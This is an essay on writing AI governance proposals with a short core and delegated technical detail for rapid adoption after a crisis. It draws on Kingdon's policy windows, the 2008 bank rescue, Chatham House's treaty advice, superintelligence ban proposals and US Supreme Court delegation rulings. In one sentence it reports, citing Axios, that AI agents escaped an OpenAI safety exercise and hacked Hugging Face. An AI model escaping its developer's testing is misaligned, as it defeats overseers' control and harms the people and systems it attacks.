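# AI governance proposals with a short core and layered detail, designed for adoption in a crisis

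## What a layered proposal is and why crises favour simple ones

A layered proposal is a draft law or international agreement that separates a short core from the detail. Decision-makers read and vote on the core, which states the aim, whom the rule covers, the main duty or power, and who is in charge. Each layer adds detail that can be settled or changed separately, as when an agency writes technical rules or the members of a treaty revise an annex.

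Many people who work on AI governance (the laws, agreements and institutions that steer how companies and states build and use AI) doubt that governments will adopt binding rules in quiet times. They expect the chance to come after a disaster or a bad scare, when lawmakers have days or weeks to act. A breach in July 2026 involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face has already set off one round of bills in the US Congress. But a rule simple enough to pass that quickly may well be a bad one. Layering is an attempt to let lawmakers act quickly without leaving a bad rule in place for decades.

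### Why the draft has to exist already

*The Political Economy of Crisis Management* (Congleton 2004) defines a crisis as an unpleasant surprise that demands an urgent response. Many serious problems don't meet this definition. The strain on public pensions in rich countries, for example, has been predictable for decades. AI is a less clear case because experts have warned of AI disasters for years, but the particular event and its date would still be a surprise.

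The standard account of what happens next comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied US federal politics for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon pictured three mostly separate streams. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe them in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as a problem stream of issues competing for policymakers' attention, a policy stream of ideas and solutions that people inside and outside government work on, and a political stream that includes elections and the national mood. Now and then the three meet in a policy window, a short period, often after a shocking event, when a change that was politically impossible can pass. The people Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs" spend years pushing a favoured solution and, when a window opens, try to tie it to the problem of the day.

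A policy proposal has to be ready before a government turns to the problem it addresses. Attention shifts in days, while a workable answer takes years or decades to develop and to become acceptable to the people who must agree to it, a process Kingdon called softening. By the time the window opens, in his words, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, compares the moment to a space launch, which the controllers abort unless every condition is right. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone can use them.

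The economist Milton Friedman had reached much the same view from the entrepreneur's side. In a passage from his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, reproduced in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023), he wrote that only a crisis produces real change and that people's response depends on the ideas "lying around". He saw his job as keeping alternatives alive until the politically impossible became inevitable.

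DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 journal articles that applied Kingdon's framework between 2014 and 2022, but they also report the complaint that researchers use its terms loosely and rarely test them. Cairney adds two qualifications that matter to a drafter. First, a study of Canadian politics found that elections open windows more often than anything else, so not every window comes as a surprise. Second, in a crisis deep enough to discredit the people in charge, their old ideas can lose their standing too, and the slow softening may not be necessary.

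American cases fit the basic claim fairly well. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm traces the 2008 bank rescue, which Congress passed within days, to a three-page proposal that the US Treasury had drafted months earlier. After the SolarWinds hack of 2020, Congress took two years to pass a law on reporting cyber incidents, and drew heavily on recommendations that an official commission had published nine months before the hack became public. Within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support became central to the PATRIOT Act. gabsherm is an advocate who chose these examples because they fit, and concedes that all three texts came out of relationships inside government. An outside group with an equally good draft might not have been able to get it adopted.

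### What haste does to a text

The time available can be very short. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* lists bills that British governments have hurried through Parliament since 1974. Each went through the House of Commons in one day unless the list notes otherwise. *Crisis Management* quotes Sir David Omand, a former British security and intelligence coordinator, warning ministers that in an emergency they would make more decisions with less information than they were used to.

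People in that position take shortcuts, relying on emotion, habit and gut instinct and favouring what they already know. Cairney advises telling them a simple story about the problem instead of sending more evidence, which can backfire. This favours a one-page proposal. A member of parliament can read it before the debate, repeat it to a journalist without notes and defend it to a hostile colleague, but can't do any of this with an eighty-page bill.

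There is limited direct evidence that short texts pass more easily. The best evidence comes from the bill that authorised Britain's notice of withdrawal from the European Union. The Lords committee normally objects to rushed legislation, but according to UK Parliament's *Fast tracking of Brexit bill should not set a precedent*, the bill's "brevity and simplicity" eased the committee's concerns. However, this is only one bill, a referendum result supported it, and its brevity did not indicate how consequential it would be.

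Long laws can also pass in a crisis. Laer (2017), in *Patterns of lawmaking*, finds that legislators under pressure to be seen acting write "Christmas tree laws", to which they attach many proposals that serve their own constituencies. Brevity seems necessary only in the part that people argue about in public, and a drafter should expect others to attach provisions of their own.

The qualities that help a short rule pass can also make it crude. Hartwell (2022) notes that mental short cuts let officials bypass slow procedures in a crisis, but also lead to oversimplification and some rigidity afterwards. The usual example is Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act, which became law in July 1991 after a run of dog attacks. UK Parliament's *Constitution Committee sets out fast-track legislation proposals* (2009) lists it among the fast-tracked laws that the committee considered. Its best-known provision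 bans certain types of dog, which is easy to understand. But breed is only a proxy for danger, and the British Veterinary Association holds that the Act has not made people safer. In 2018 a committee of MPs called a change to the breed rules desirable and achievable, but three years later the government had done nothing about it. After another series of attacks, ministers added one more type, the American Bully XL, at the end of 2023 and proposed no other reform (Weir, 2024, *Dangerous Dogs*).

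The Act did have a layer that lets a minister add a type of dog to the ban by order, without a new statute. This made the ban easy to extend but did not help anyone replace breed with a better measure.

Haste can also produce a text too vague to have any effect. Cairney describes British policy on "prevention", the idea of intervening early in people's lives instead of paying for the consequences later. Ministers embraced it enthusiastically but never worked out what anyone should do. A proposal whose core contains no definite duty risks the same outcome.

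### One rule, built up in layers

An invented rule shows the parts. Suppose that hackers have used an AI model to shut down several hospitals, and a legislator proposes this:

> No company may release a very large AI model until the AI Office has tested it and found that it will not help people attack essential services.

That is a complete core, with an aim (protecting essential services), a group it covers, a duty and a body in charge. But it leaves "very large" and the tests undefined. And if the Office has no staff on the day the law takes effect, the sentence amounts to a ban on new models, which its author may not have intended.

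The usual way to fill the holes is delegation, a legislature's grant to an agency of the power to make binding rules within stated limits:

> The Office shall define "very large" and set the tests by regulation. The definition may not cover a model that cost less than $100 million to train.

This would be a framework law if it also set penalties. A framework law is a statute that sets aims, scope, powers and penalties and leaves the technical requirements to an agency. The $100 million is a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation, measured in operations or cost, above which the rule covers a model or its developer.

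The accidental ban needs a different remedy, a staged obligation. This is a duty that begins on a later date, at a larger size of company, or once a stated condition is met:

> Companies shall register such models at once. The ban on releasing them untested begins after twelve months, or after twenty-four for companies with yearly revenue below $500 million.

Now the Office has a year to hire people and write tests. It might waste the year, or companies might spend it lobbying for delay. A default trigger deals with that, and with the next emergency. It produces a legal effect, or opens an emergency power, when a stated event happens or a deadline passes, without new legislation:

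> If the Office has set no tests within twelve months, no company may release a model above the $100 million limit without the minister's written consent. If a covered model disables a hospital or a power network, the Office may suspend access to it for thirty days.

The sentence about the missed deadline is a statutory hammer, a provision that imposes a strict rule by default if an agency is late with a better one. This gives companies that would otherwise gain from delay a reason to want the tests finished.

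If several countries wanted the same rule, they could put the one-sentence duty in a treaty and the size limit and tests in an annex. Members could then amend the annex by a two-thirds vote without ratifying the whole treaty again. Diplomats could write all of it before a crisis. Such a text is an off-the-shelf agreement, a treaty or accord that its drafters hold until it is politically possible to adopt it.

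### Two tests

The first test of any layered proposal is whether it is still as easy to adopt as its core alone. In the example, one sentence has become a page, and the added detail could make adoption easier or harder. Delegation takes questions out of the debate that no legislature could settle in a week, and the later start for smaller companies may placate some opponents. But each addition is also something to attack. An opponent can call the delegation a blank cheque and the hammer a ban, and a rival legislator can ask why the limit is $100 million and not $50 million.

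The second test is whether anyone can correct the rule afterwards. The danger is lock-in, where a rule persists after the reasons for its form have gone because changing it takes a new political effort. Critics of big government describe a ratchet effect. The Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* says that some emergency agencies and laws outlast the crisis. Neglecting a policy after it is adopted also does damage. The Institute for Government's *Rapid policy making* cites Britain's scheme for housing Ukrainian refugees, which had no plan for what councils should do when the placements ended, leaving more refugees at risk of homelessness.

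In the invented rule, the Office can revise its tests whenever it learns something, but it can't lower the $100 million threshold. If dangerous models become cheap to train, only the legislature can fix the law, and by then the hospital crisis may no longer be getting attention. Layering makes mistakes in the detail easy to fix but leaves the core as hard to change as ever, so it matters which of the two is more likely to be wrong. A sunset clause, under which the law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, at least makes the legislature reconsider the law.

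Correction also takes staff and time, and crises use up both. *Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) introduces a study of British statutory instruments, the detailed rules that ministers make under existing laws, from 1987 to 2022. Output fell steeply in nearly every policy area after the change of government in 2015 and the Brexit crisis that followed. A drafter who leaves the detail for later is relying on officials who may be busy with the emergency.

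### Chatham House's version for AI

The fullest recent statement of the idea for AI comes from Chatham House, a policy institute in London. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, start from the view that binding international rules are close to impossible at present. The United States and China each put national advantage first, and companies outspend their regulators many times over. A crisis could weaken the vetoes for a while. They therefore recommend drafting treaties and agreements now, and set three conditions for such a text to work:

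- Its core architecture, meaning scope and function, must be fixed. States should already agree on the key obligations, the wording, how to implement them and, in general terms, how to handle compliance.
- It must be modular, so that negotiators can match the sectors, actors and institutions to the crisis that actually happens, and it should allow tailoring and amendment after adoption.
- Those who implement it must be ready to use established enforcement bodies, alone or alongside new ones.

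They want domestic law to match, with emergency powers that take effect when pre-defined conditions are met. These powers, such as demanding data quickly or temporarily restricting a system, would be subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny.

Wilkinson and colleagues take as their model the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a family of refrigerant gases under the ozone treaty. A draft existed years before governments were willing to adopt it, and once they were, they agreed relatively quickly. This supports drafting early, but Kigali followed a slow political shift rather than a disaster, so it is weak evidence of how such a text would fare in a crisis. A fixed core also requires states to agree in advance on obligations and the outline of enforcement, yet Wilkinson and colleagues recommend early drafting partly because it lets states postpone the hard questions of enforcement,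 burden-sharing and sovereignty until they approve the text. These two parts of the advice are in tension, because postponing those questions leaves the core unsettled on the issues where negotiations usually fail.

Their case for using existing bodies has stronger support, from the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, the causes were reasonably clear, and central banks, finance ministries and the G20 were already there to act. New capital rules followed, along with a scoring system for the world's most important banks. A high enough score automatically brings stricter supervision, so the system is in effect a default trigger. Poorer countries had little say in any of it. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response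 to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally, because no institution had the jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.

COVID-19 shows that a crisis can be vast and urgent without producing a strong international regime. Estimates of excess deaths run from 19.2 to 36.3 million. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020, so in a sense there was a timely trigger for action. But the organisation had no means of enforcement, and governments acted separately, quarrelling over the origin of the virus and competing for vaccines. The resulting Pandemic Agreement leaves critical matters, including fair access to vaccines, non-binding or without guidance.

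From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the harm is undeniable and affects all the major powers alike, in a field with trusted experts and working institutions. Three cases chosen for their variety can't establish that, but the 14 studies that Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont collect similarly find that crises raise hopes of transformation and often end in partial or symbolic change. One of those studies compared 80 countries during the pandemic. Policy changed in similar bursts in federal and non-federal countries, but death rates were significantly higher in the federal ones, which suggests that they had more trouble carrying the measures out.

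An AI disaster could easily resemble the pandemic more than the bank failures. Private companies hold most of the information about how their systems fail, the cause might stay in dispute for months, and each of the two leading powers would have a motive to blame the other. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" to governments agreeing before anything goes wrong.

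## Writing the short core

Drafters who take Chatham House's advice and fix the core in advance first have to decide what goes into it. Besides the aim, coverage, main duty and body in charge, it probably needs limits on the power, because opponents will ask about them at once and a sponsor with no answer has to improvise. The invented rule about attacks on hospitals began without any. Written out as a full core, it might read:

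> 1. This Act protects hospitals and power, water and payment networks against attacks that use AI.
> 2. It covers any company that sells or gives away, in this country, an AI model that cost more than $100 million to train.
> 3. The company may not release the model until the AI Office has tested it and found that it gives no substantial help to attackers.
> 4. The Office must decide within sixty days and publish its reasons.
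> 5. The company may challenge the decision in court. The Office may use this power only for the purpose in clause 1, and loses it after four years unless the legislature renews it.

That is well under a page, and almost every phrase decides a disputed question. The narrow aim in clause 1 stops the Office from refusing a model because of bad medical advice or political leanings. The words "gives away" in clause 2 extend the bill to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run, so many of those developers will oppose the bill.

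The word "release" in clause 3 may matter most. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an OpenAI safety exercise, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A duty that begins at release does not cover a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The drafter could start the duty at training or internal testing, but that would be a different bill, with inspectors inside the companies and different opponents.

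The page can leave out how the Office tests, what counts as a training cost, the forms, the fees, the staffing and the scale of ordinary fines. As a rough guide, it can omit anything that wouldn't change a legislator's vote. This doesn't always work, because some dull details have large financial effects. For instance, if training costs include failed experiments, more companies will cross the $100 million line, and their lobbyists will notice this before legislators do.

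### Summaries and slogans

When a one-page summary is backed by a finished bill, the sponsor's staff can look up the answers to questions about it. A slogan with no bill behind it can look the same on the page, but staff have to invent the answers, and two of them may give different ones.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, was close to a slogan when it first appeared. On September 3, 2026, Sanders's office announced "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Axios noted that no outsiders had the full text. Sanders described superintelligence that day as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond our control.

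Twenty days later the sponsors unveiled the bill. The office's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has a much wider definition. It covers systems with capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, systems easily modified to reach that level, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, also includes the last group but describes the first as systems that exceed human ability, without "match".

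The word "match" could decide whether the ban applies to products already on sale. Nobody claims to have built a mind smarter than any human and beyond control. But on the day of Sanders's announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means a system about as capable as people at most mental work. If "match" is the test, Astra is arguably illegal, and under the summary a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of illegal systems.

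In other respects the summary is a decent core. It names the harm, the ban, the body in charge and the penalties, which run to 20 years in prison for individuals. It is weak on limits. Development of advanced AI stops until the agency is running and has "clear rules" in place, but the summary sets no deadline, so the ban would become permanent if the agency never finished its rules.

### What the diffusion studies found

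The case for brevity has rested so far on a few examples. The nearest thing to systematic evidence comes from research on policy diffusion, the spread of laws from one government to others. The US states suit this research well because there are fifty of them, they have similar powers, and they often copy one another.

Nicholson-Crotty (2009), in *The Politics of Diffusion*, examined 57 policies that spread among US states between 1850 and 2001 and asked why some took a few years and others took decades. Legislators often wait to see how a policy works elsewhere. He argued that they skip the wait when the issue is salient (the public cares about it) and the policy is simple enough for a layperson to judge, because they can win votes at once and have less need to learn from other states. Consistent with his argument, salient, simple policies spread fastest.

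Makse and Volden (2011), in *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations*, studied 27 criminal-justice policies from 1973 to 2002 to learn what made a state more likely to adopt one. They borrowed a list of attributes from Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how new products and practices spread. States were less likely to adopt complex policies. A policy's advantage over whatever it replaced and its compatibility with what the state had done before also mattered. The compatibility result may be as useful to a drafter as the one on complexity, because it suggests that an AI rule modelled on a familiar system, such as the licensing of medicines, might be adopted even if it is somewhat complicated.

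A later replication, *Policy Diffusion Speed*, tested whether salience and complexity interact, using a much larger database that pools several earlier collections of state policies. Complexity again weakened the effect of salience, but the result varied substantially across collections. The direction of the interaction therefore seems fairly reliable, while its size is very uncertain.

The interaction between salience and complexity matters when writing for a crisis because a disaster suddenly makes an issue salient. If complexity cancels part of the benefit of that salience, a complicated proposal gains less from the disaster than a simple one.

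These studies give only limited support for that conclusion, though. They cover ordinary state lawmaking over years, in which each legislature could watch the others, while Congress after an AI disaster would decide once, quickly, and perhaps with nobody to copy. Simple policies may also tend to be cheap or popular, which would speed their adoption regardless of their simplicity. And we can't learn much about simple proposals that failed everywhere from a sample of policies that spread.

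The whole layering strategy depends on legislators treating a complex policy as simple once it is split into a simple core and technical layers, and the diffusion studies did not test whether they do. In those studies, a policy is complex if judging it takes specialist knowledge, and its page count hardly matters. By that standard, testing AI models for dangerous abilities is complex whether the bill has one page or eighty.

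### The three-page bank rescue

The US Treasury tried something close to the recommended method in 2008. Early that year the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, worried that he had neither the legal authority nor the money to deal with a general banking collapse, and he asked his staff to work out options with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Two of his advisers, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote them up as "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan". Bank Director's *Break the Glass* describes a meeting in April when Paulson took both men to see the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke. The memo's four options were to buy banks' bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, refinance the underlying home loans, or buy shares in the banks to give them capital.

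gabsherm dates the Treasury's three-page proposal to months before the crisis, but what the Treasury had in the spring was this memo. Officials wrote the bill in a few days in September. By then the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG had failed and investors were pulling out of money market funds, which, as Swagel (2009) recalls, pushed the Treasury to ask Congress for $700 billion to buy illiquid assets. So the analysis was ready in advance and the legal text was not.

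The text was short. It let the Secretary buy up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets over two years, on terms of his choosing, and required him to report to Congress periodically. It also provided that his decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". Officials presumably feared that lawsuits would stall the purchases while banks were failing. Many members of Congress saw a demand for unchecked power over a vast sum. Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, attacked both the scope of the request and its lack of detail. Because the text contained so little else, the bar on review drew much of the attention.

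Negotiators turned the three pages into about 110 within roughly a week. The House of Representatives rejected the result on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell 777 points that day. The Senate then passed a still longer version, and on October 3 the House accepted it by 263 to 171. The main additions were these:

| Addition to the three-page request | In the bill that the House rejected? | What it changed in the rescue |
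|---|---|---|
| Court review of the Secretary's decisions | Yes | Ended the claim to unreviewable power |
| Money in instalments, with Congress able to block the last $350 billion | Yes | Gave Congress a second decision on half the sum |
| An oversight panel and a special inspector general | Yes | Put outsiders in a position to check the spending |
| Limits on executive pay, and a stake for taxpayers in banks that took aid | Yes | Made aid less generous to its recipients |
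| Power to buy "any other financial instrument" needed for stability | Yes | Allowed the Treasury to buy bank shares |
| Deposit insurance raised from $100,000 to $250,000 per account | No | Reassured savers, but left the purchase power alone |
| Tax breaks, and equal insurance cover for mental illness | No | Nothing |

The bill that failed already contained almost all the changes to the rescue itself. The 58 extra votes came after the Senate added the deposit insurance and many tax breaks, so if changes to the text won any votes, it was mostly through provisions with little or no connection to buying bank assets. The share crash and frightened constituents were also moving votes in those few days, and we can't cleanly separate these effects. I suspect far fewer than the original 205 members would have voted for the bill if it had kept the bar on review, but no one can know, because Congress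 never voted on the three-page version.

The power to buy "any other financial instrument" turned out to matter most. The three-page request covered only mortgage-related assets, so the long act gave the Treasury a broader power than the short one would have. To use it, the Secretary had only to consult the Fed's chairman and notify Congress in writing. Outside analysts quickly saw that the Treasury could buy shares in banks, and Brookings' *Making the Rescue Package Work* discusses how to buy both shares and assets. On October 14, eleven days after the House vote, the government announced that it would put $250 billion of capital into banks. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008), told its clients that the Treasury was using "extraordinary discretion". In November Paulson dropped the plan to buy bad assets, which had been the whole public case for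 the law.

The switch was probably right. Nobody knew how to price the assets, and buying them would have taken a long time to organise, while the Treasury could buy shares quickly and did so in nearly 700 lenders. It could change course quickly partly because the April memo had included buying shares. But legislators got a different plan from the one they had voted for. Six months after the act passed, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which the act had created, was still asking what the Treasury's strategy was. US courts may also be less willing to accept such open wording today.

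### Two short texts on AI

The best-known short texts on AI are public appeals, not bills, so it would be unfair to expect them to contain a full core. But politicians looking for something to adopt will find them first.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence statement that has since gathered 134,015 signatures, by the institute's count. The statement, reprinted in the AI Safety Newsletter, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Unlike most slogans, it specifies what to forbid and when to lift the ban. However, it does not define superintelligence or specify who imposes the ban, who decides that scientists agree, or how much public support is enough.

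The vagueness very likely helped attract the signatures. The first signatories listed in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The two would probably disagree about the powers of a federal AI agency.

Legislators did use the statement. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. The findings in the text from his office quote the statement as evidence that experts are worried, but the operative rule is about data centre construction. The September bill from Sanders and Casar comes closer to the statement's demand, but the Associated Press judged it unlikely to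 pass in a Republican Congress.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on September 8 through a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister to support the bill, and the government refused.

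Scher, Abecassis and colleagues show what the sentence might mean as law in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and they estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, an existing model, took about four times that many. In practice, this ban on superintelligence would also ban training new models as large as some already in use. There may be good reasons for so low a limit, since algorithms keep improving and nobody knows where the danger starts. But someone could sign the October statement without realizing that it might lead to such a limit.

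The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared a month before the statement, at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. It asks governments to agree on international red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Red lines are things that no one may do with AI or let an AI system do. The call sets a deadline and a form of agreement, but leaves diplomats and scientists to work out the list of red lines. The organisers give ten examples, from AI control of nuclear launches to systems that copy themselves without permission, but say they endorse none in particular.

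The organisers left out the word "extinction" because most of the heads of state would not have signed a text that included it. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful models, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds large models.

The campaign then held six workshops in five countries over six months, and the same six areas of risk came up each time, including loss of control, cyberattacks and mass manipulation. This is some progress, but much work remains to turn these areas into limits that an inspector could check.

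By September 2026, AI governance had high-level political attention. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at that month's General Assembly, up from five speeches four years earlier, and the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety of advanced AI (Center on International Cooperation, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*). At that meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against any drift towards global governance. Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*). The United States did accept a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

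In late November, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, the UN Secretary-General asked countries to develop a framework for AI risks within another year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports. When the moment it had been waiting for came, the campaign had a coalition and a date but no finished list of red lines, so governments that wanted to act still had to decide what to prohibit first. American opposition might have blocked even a finished list.

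### Could two agencies build opposite regimes?

A drafter can check a core by giving only that page to two officials who disagree about AI and asking each which company they would write to first, what they would order it to do, and what it could refuse. They can choose different forms or test methods, but if one would shut down a product and the other wouldn't write to any company, the core isn't finished.

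The superintelligence statement fails this check. An official who thinks superintelligence is decades away would leave every company alone, while one who shares the fears of Scher and colleagues would stop all the largest training runs. The summary of the Sanders bill fails because of the word "match". Officials couldn't start applying the red lines call until each had picked some lines.

The bank rescue act fails too. In that case, the same department prepared one regime and then built the other. The change did less harm than it might have because Congress had fixed the aim, capped the money and appointed overseers. A drafter who doesn't know which remedy will work could reasonably leave the means open in the same way. But a power to forbid things has no natural equivalent of the $700 billion cap, so an AI bill has to rely more on written limits to constrain that power.

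The invented core at the start of this section also has a gap, because it gives no baseline for "substantial help". An official who compares a model with what a skilled hacker can already do would pass nearly everything, while one who compares it with what a beginner can find through a search engine might pass almost nothing. Clause 3 could instead require that the model give a beginner no more help than tools already on sale. Both officials would then be measuring the same thing, though the Office would still have to work out how to measure it.

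## Leaving technical detail to an agency

Even with a baseline for "substantial help", clause 3 of the invented core leaves somebody to decide who counts as a beginner, which attacks to try and how many attempts to allow. The answers will change as models improve, so the drafter will want to delegate them. In a hurry, the result might be this:

> The AI Office shall make such rules as it considers necessary to keep advanced AI safe.

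A clause that only leaves the technical detail to an agency is short and easy to vote for, but two officials could use it to create opposite regimes, and an American court would probably block the stricter one. A better clause has to specify which decisions are left to the agency, the standard that guides them, the agency's deadline, its funding and staff, and who can challenge its rules.

### Which questions to hand over

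The legislature can leave the Office any detail that needs measuring or will soon be out of date, such as the list of test attacks. The difficulty is that some political choices look technical. A model that can find holes in a hospital's network is useful to both criminals and the hospital's security staff. Tests can measure how much it helps each group, but how much risk to accept for better defence is a political choice. Rather than leave that choice to the Office, the legislature could decide, for example, that a model that fails the tests may go to vetted security teams but not to the public.

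The statute also needs a standard to guide the Office's own choices, and American drafters have to word it with the Supreme Court in mind.

### What American courts will accept

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress alone, so Congress can't give an agency unlimited discretion. Since 1928 courts have looked in the statute for an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), about a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, collects the money from phone companies, and in early 2022 it charged them 25.2% of their projected revenue. The statute contains no figure and only requires contributions "sufficient" to support the subsidies.

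The justices upheld this by six votes to three. Congress must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, and the majority found that it had done both. The word "sufficient" means the FCC may raise neither less nor more than the subsidies need. The statute defines that need by naming the beneficiaries and limiting the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and already in wide use. The challengers wanted a numerical cap, but the majority replied that a law letting the FCC raise up to $5 trillion would include a cap without really limiting the agency. The $100 million threshold in the invented rule has the same weakness, because it limits whom the Office can regulate but not what it can demand of them.

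Congress must also give an agency more guidance when it delegates more power. It can say little when it lets an agency define a narrow technical term, but must say more when the agency's decisions could affect the whole economy. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests that lower courts may develop this idea further. An office that can stop the release of widely used AI models would probably need relatively detailed guidance. Still, the justices noted that they had "almost always" found enough guidance in the past, so a reasonably careful AI statute is unlikely to be struck down for providing too little.

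A law that leaves technical detail to an agency is more likely to fail over the meaning of a word. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, courts had to accept any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what an unclear word means, and they may consider the agency's view but don't have to follow it. If Congress bans "unsafe" models and says nothing more about the term, a judge will have the final say on its definition.

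Congress can avoid this by expressly leaving the word's definition to the agency. A court then mainly checks that the agency stayed within the limits of its authority and gave proper reasons. The opinion cites existing laws that do this, including one that requires nuclear firms to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A drafter could copy this almost word for word. Adding "as defined by regulations of the Office" after "substantial help" lengthens the core by only seven words and gives the Office a choice that would otherwise fall to a judge.

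Judges are also reluctant to read vague wording as granting a vast power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a highly consequential power must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Chief Justice Roberts lists past examples in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A law on "safe and healthful working conditions" did not let the government impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans, and a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not let it cancel $430 billion of debt. The wording of a power to make rules that "keep advanced AI safe" looks very similar to what the Court found insufficient in those cases.

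*Learning Resources* gives drafters little reason to expect that judges will read a law more loosely in an emergency. President Trump had put tariffs on goods from every trading partner under a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports. Six justices held that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. Chief Justice Roberts also wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, but only two colleagues joined that part of his opinion. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough to decide the case.

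The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) counts four separate opinions that accept the major questions doctrine in different ways, so the doctrine's scope is unsettled. In *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), the law firm Venable nevertheless expects the ruling to influence how lower courts treat claims of agency power. The case was about taxation, which the Constitution gives to Congress, and Roberts left open how he would read other powers that touch on foreign affairs. The ruling doesn't settle whether an old emergency law could support an order against an AI company.

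The safe course is to name each power and limit it. Roberts contrasted the 1977 law with statutes that clearly delegate the power to impose tariffs, one of which allows a surcharge of at most 15% for at most 150 days. A single sentence could limit an emergency power over AI in the same way, by stating what the Office may suspend and for how long.

### Deadlines, money and lawsuits

A deadline does little on its own. After the 2008 crash, Congress ordered a curb on bank trading known as the Volcker rule, and the regulators who wrote it missed several deadlines, according to The Nation's *The Volcker Rule*. The invented rule therefore has a statutory hammer.

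People drafting a law in a crisis can easily forget funding. When Congress authorises a sum for an agency, it only permits the spending, and it must vote separately to provide the money. A levy on the regulated companies avoids that second vote, and US bank regulators already fund themselves this way. Under the Supreme Court's telecoms ruling, Congress can leave the amount open if the statute makes clear what the levy pays for. But after the Court's tariff ruling, the statute must mention the levy expressly, because a general power to "regulate" won't cover it.

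Staff are harder to find than money. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that a government can't build the expertise for complex technical regulation in days or even months, so it should start before that expertise is needed. In the United States, much of that work would fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left after three months.

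The Office could get some technical help from private laboratories. The FCC uses a private company to estimate how much its fund will need, and the justices accepted the arrangement because the company only advises and the FCC decides. An AI statute that let a private auditor make the final decision would be harder to defend in court.

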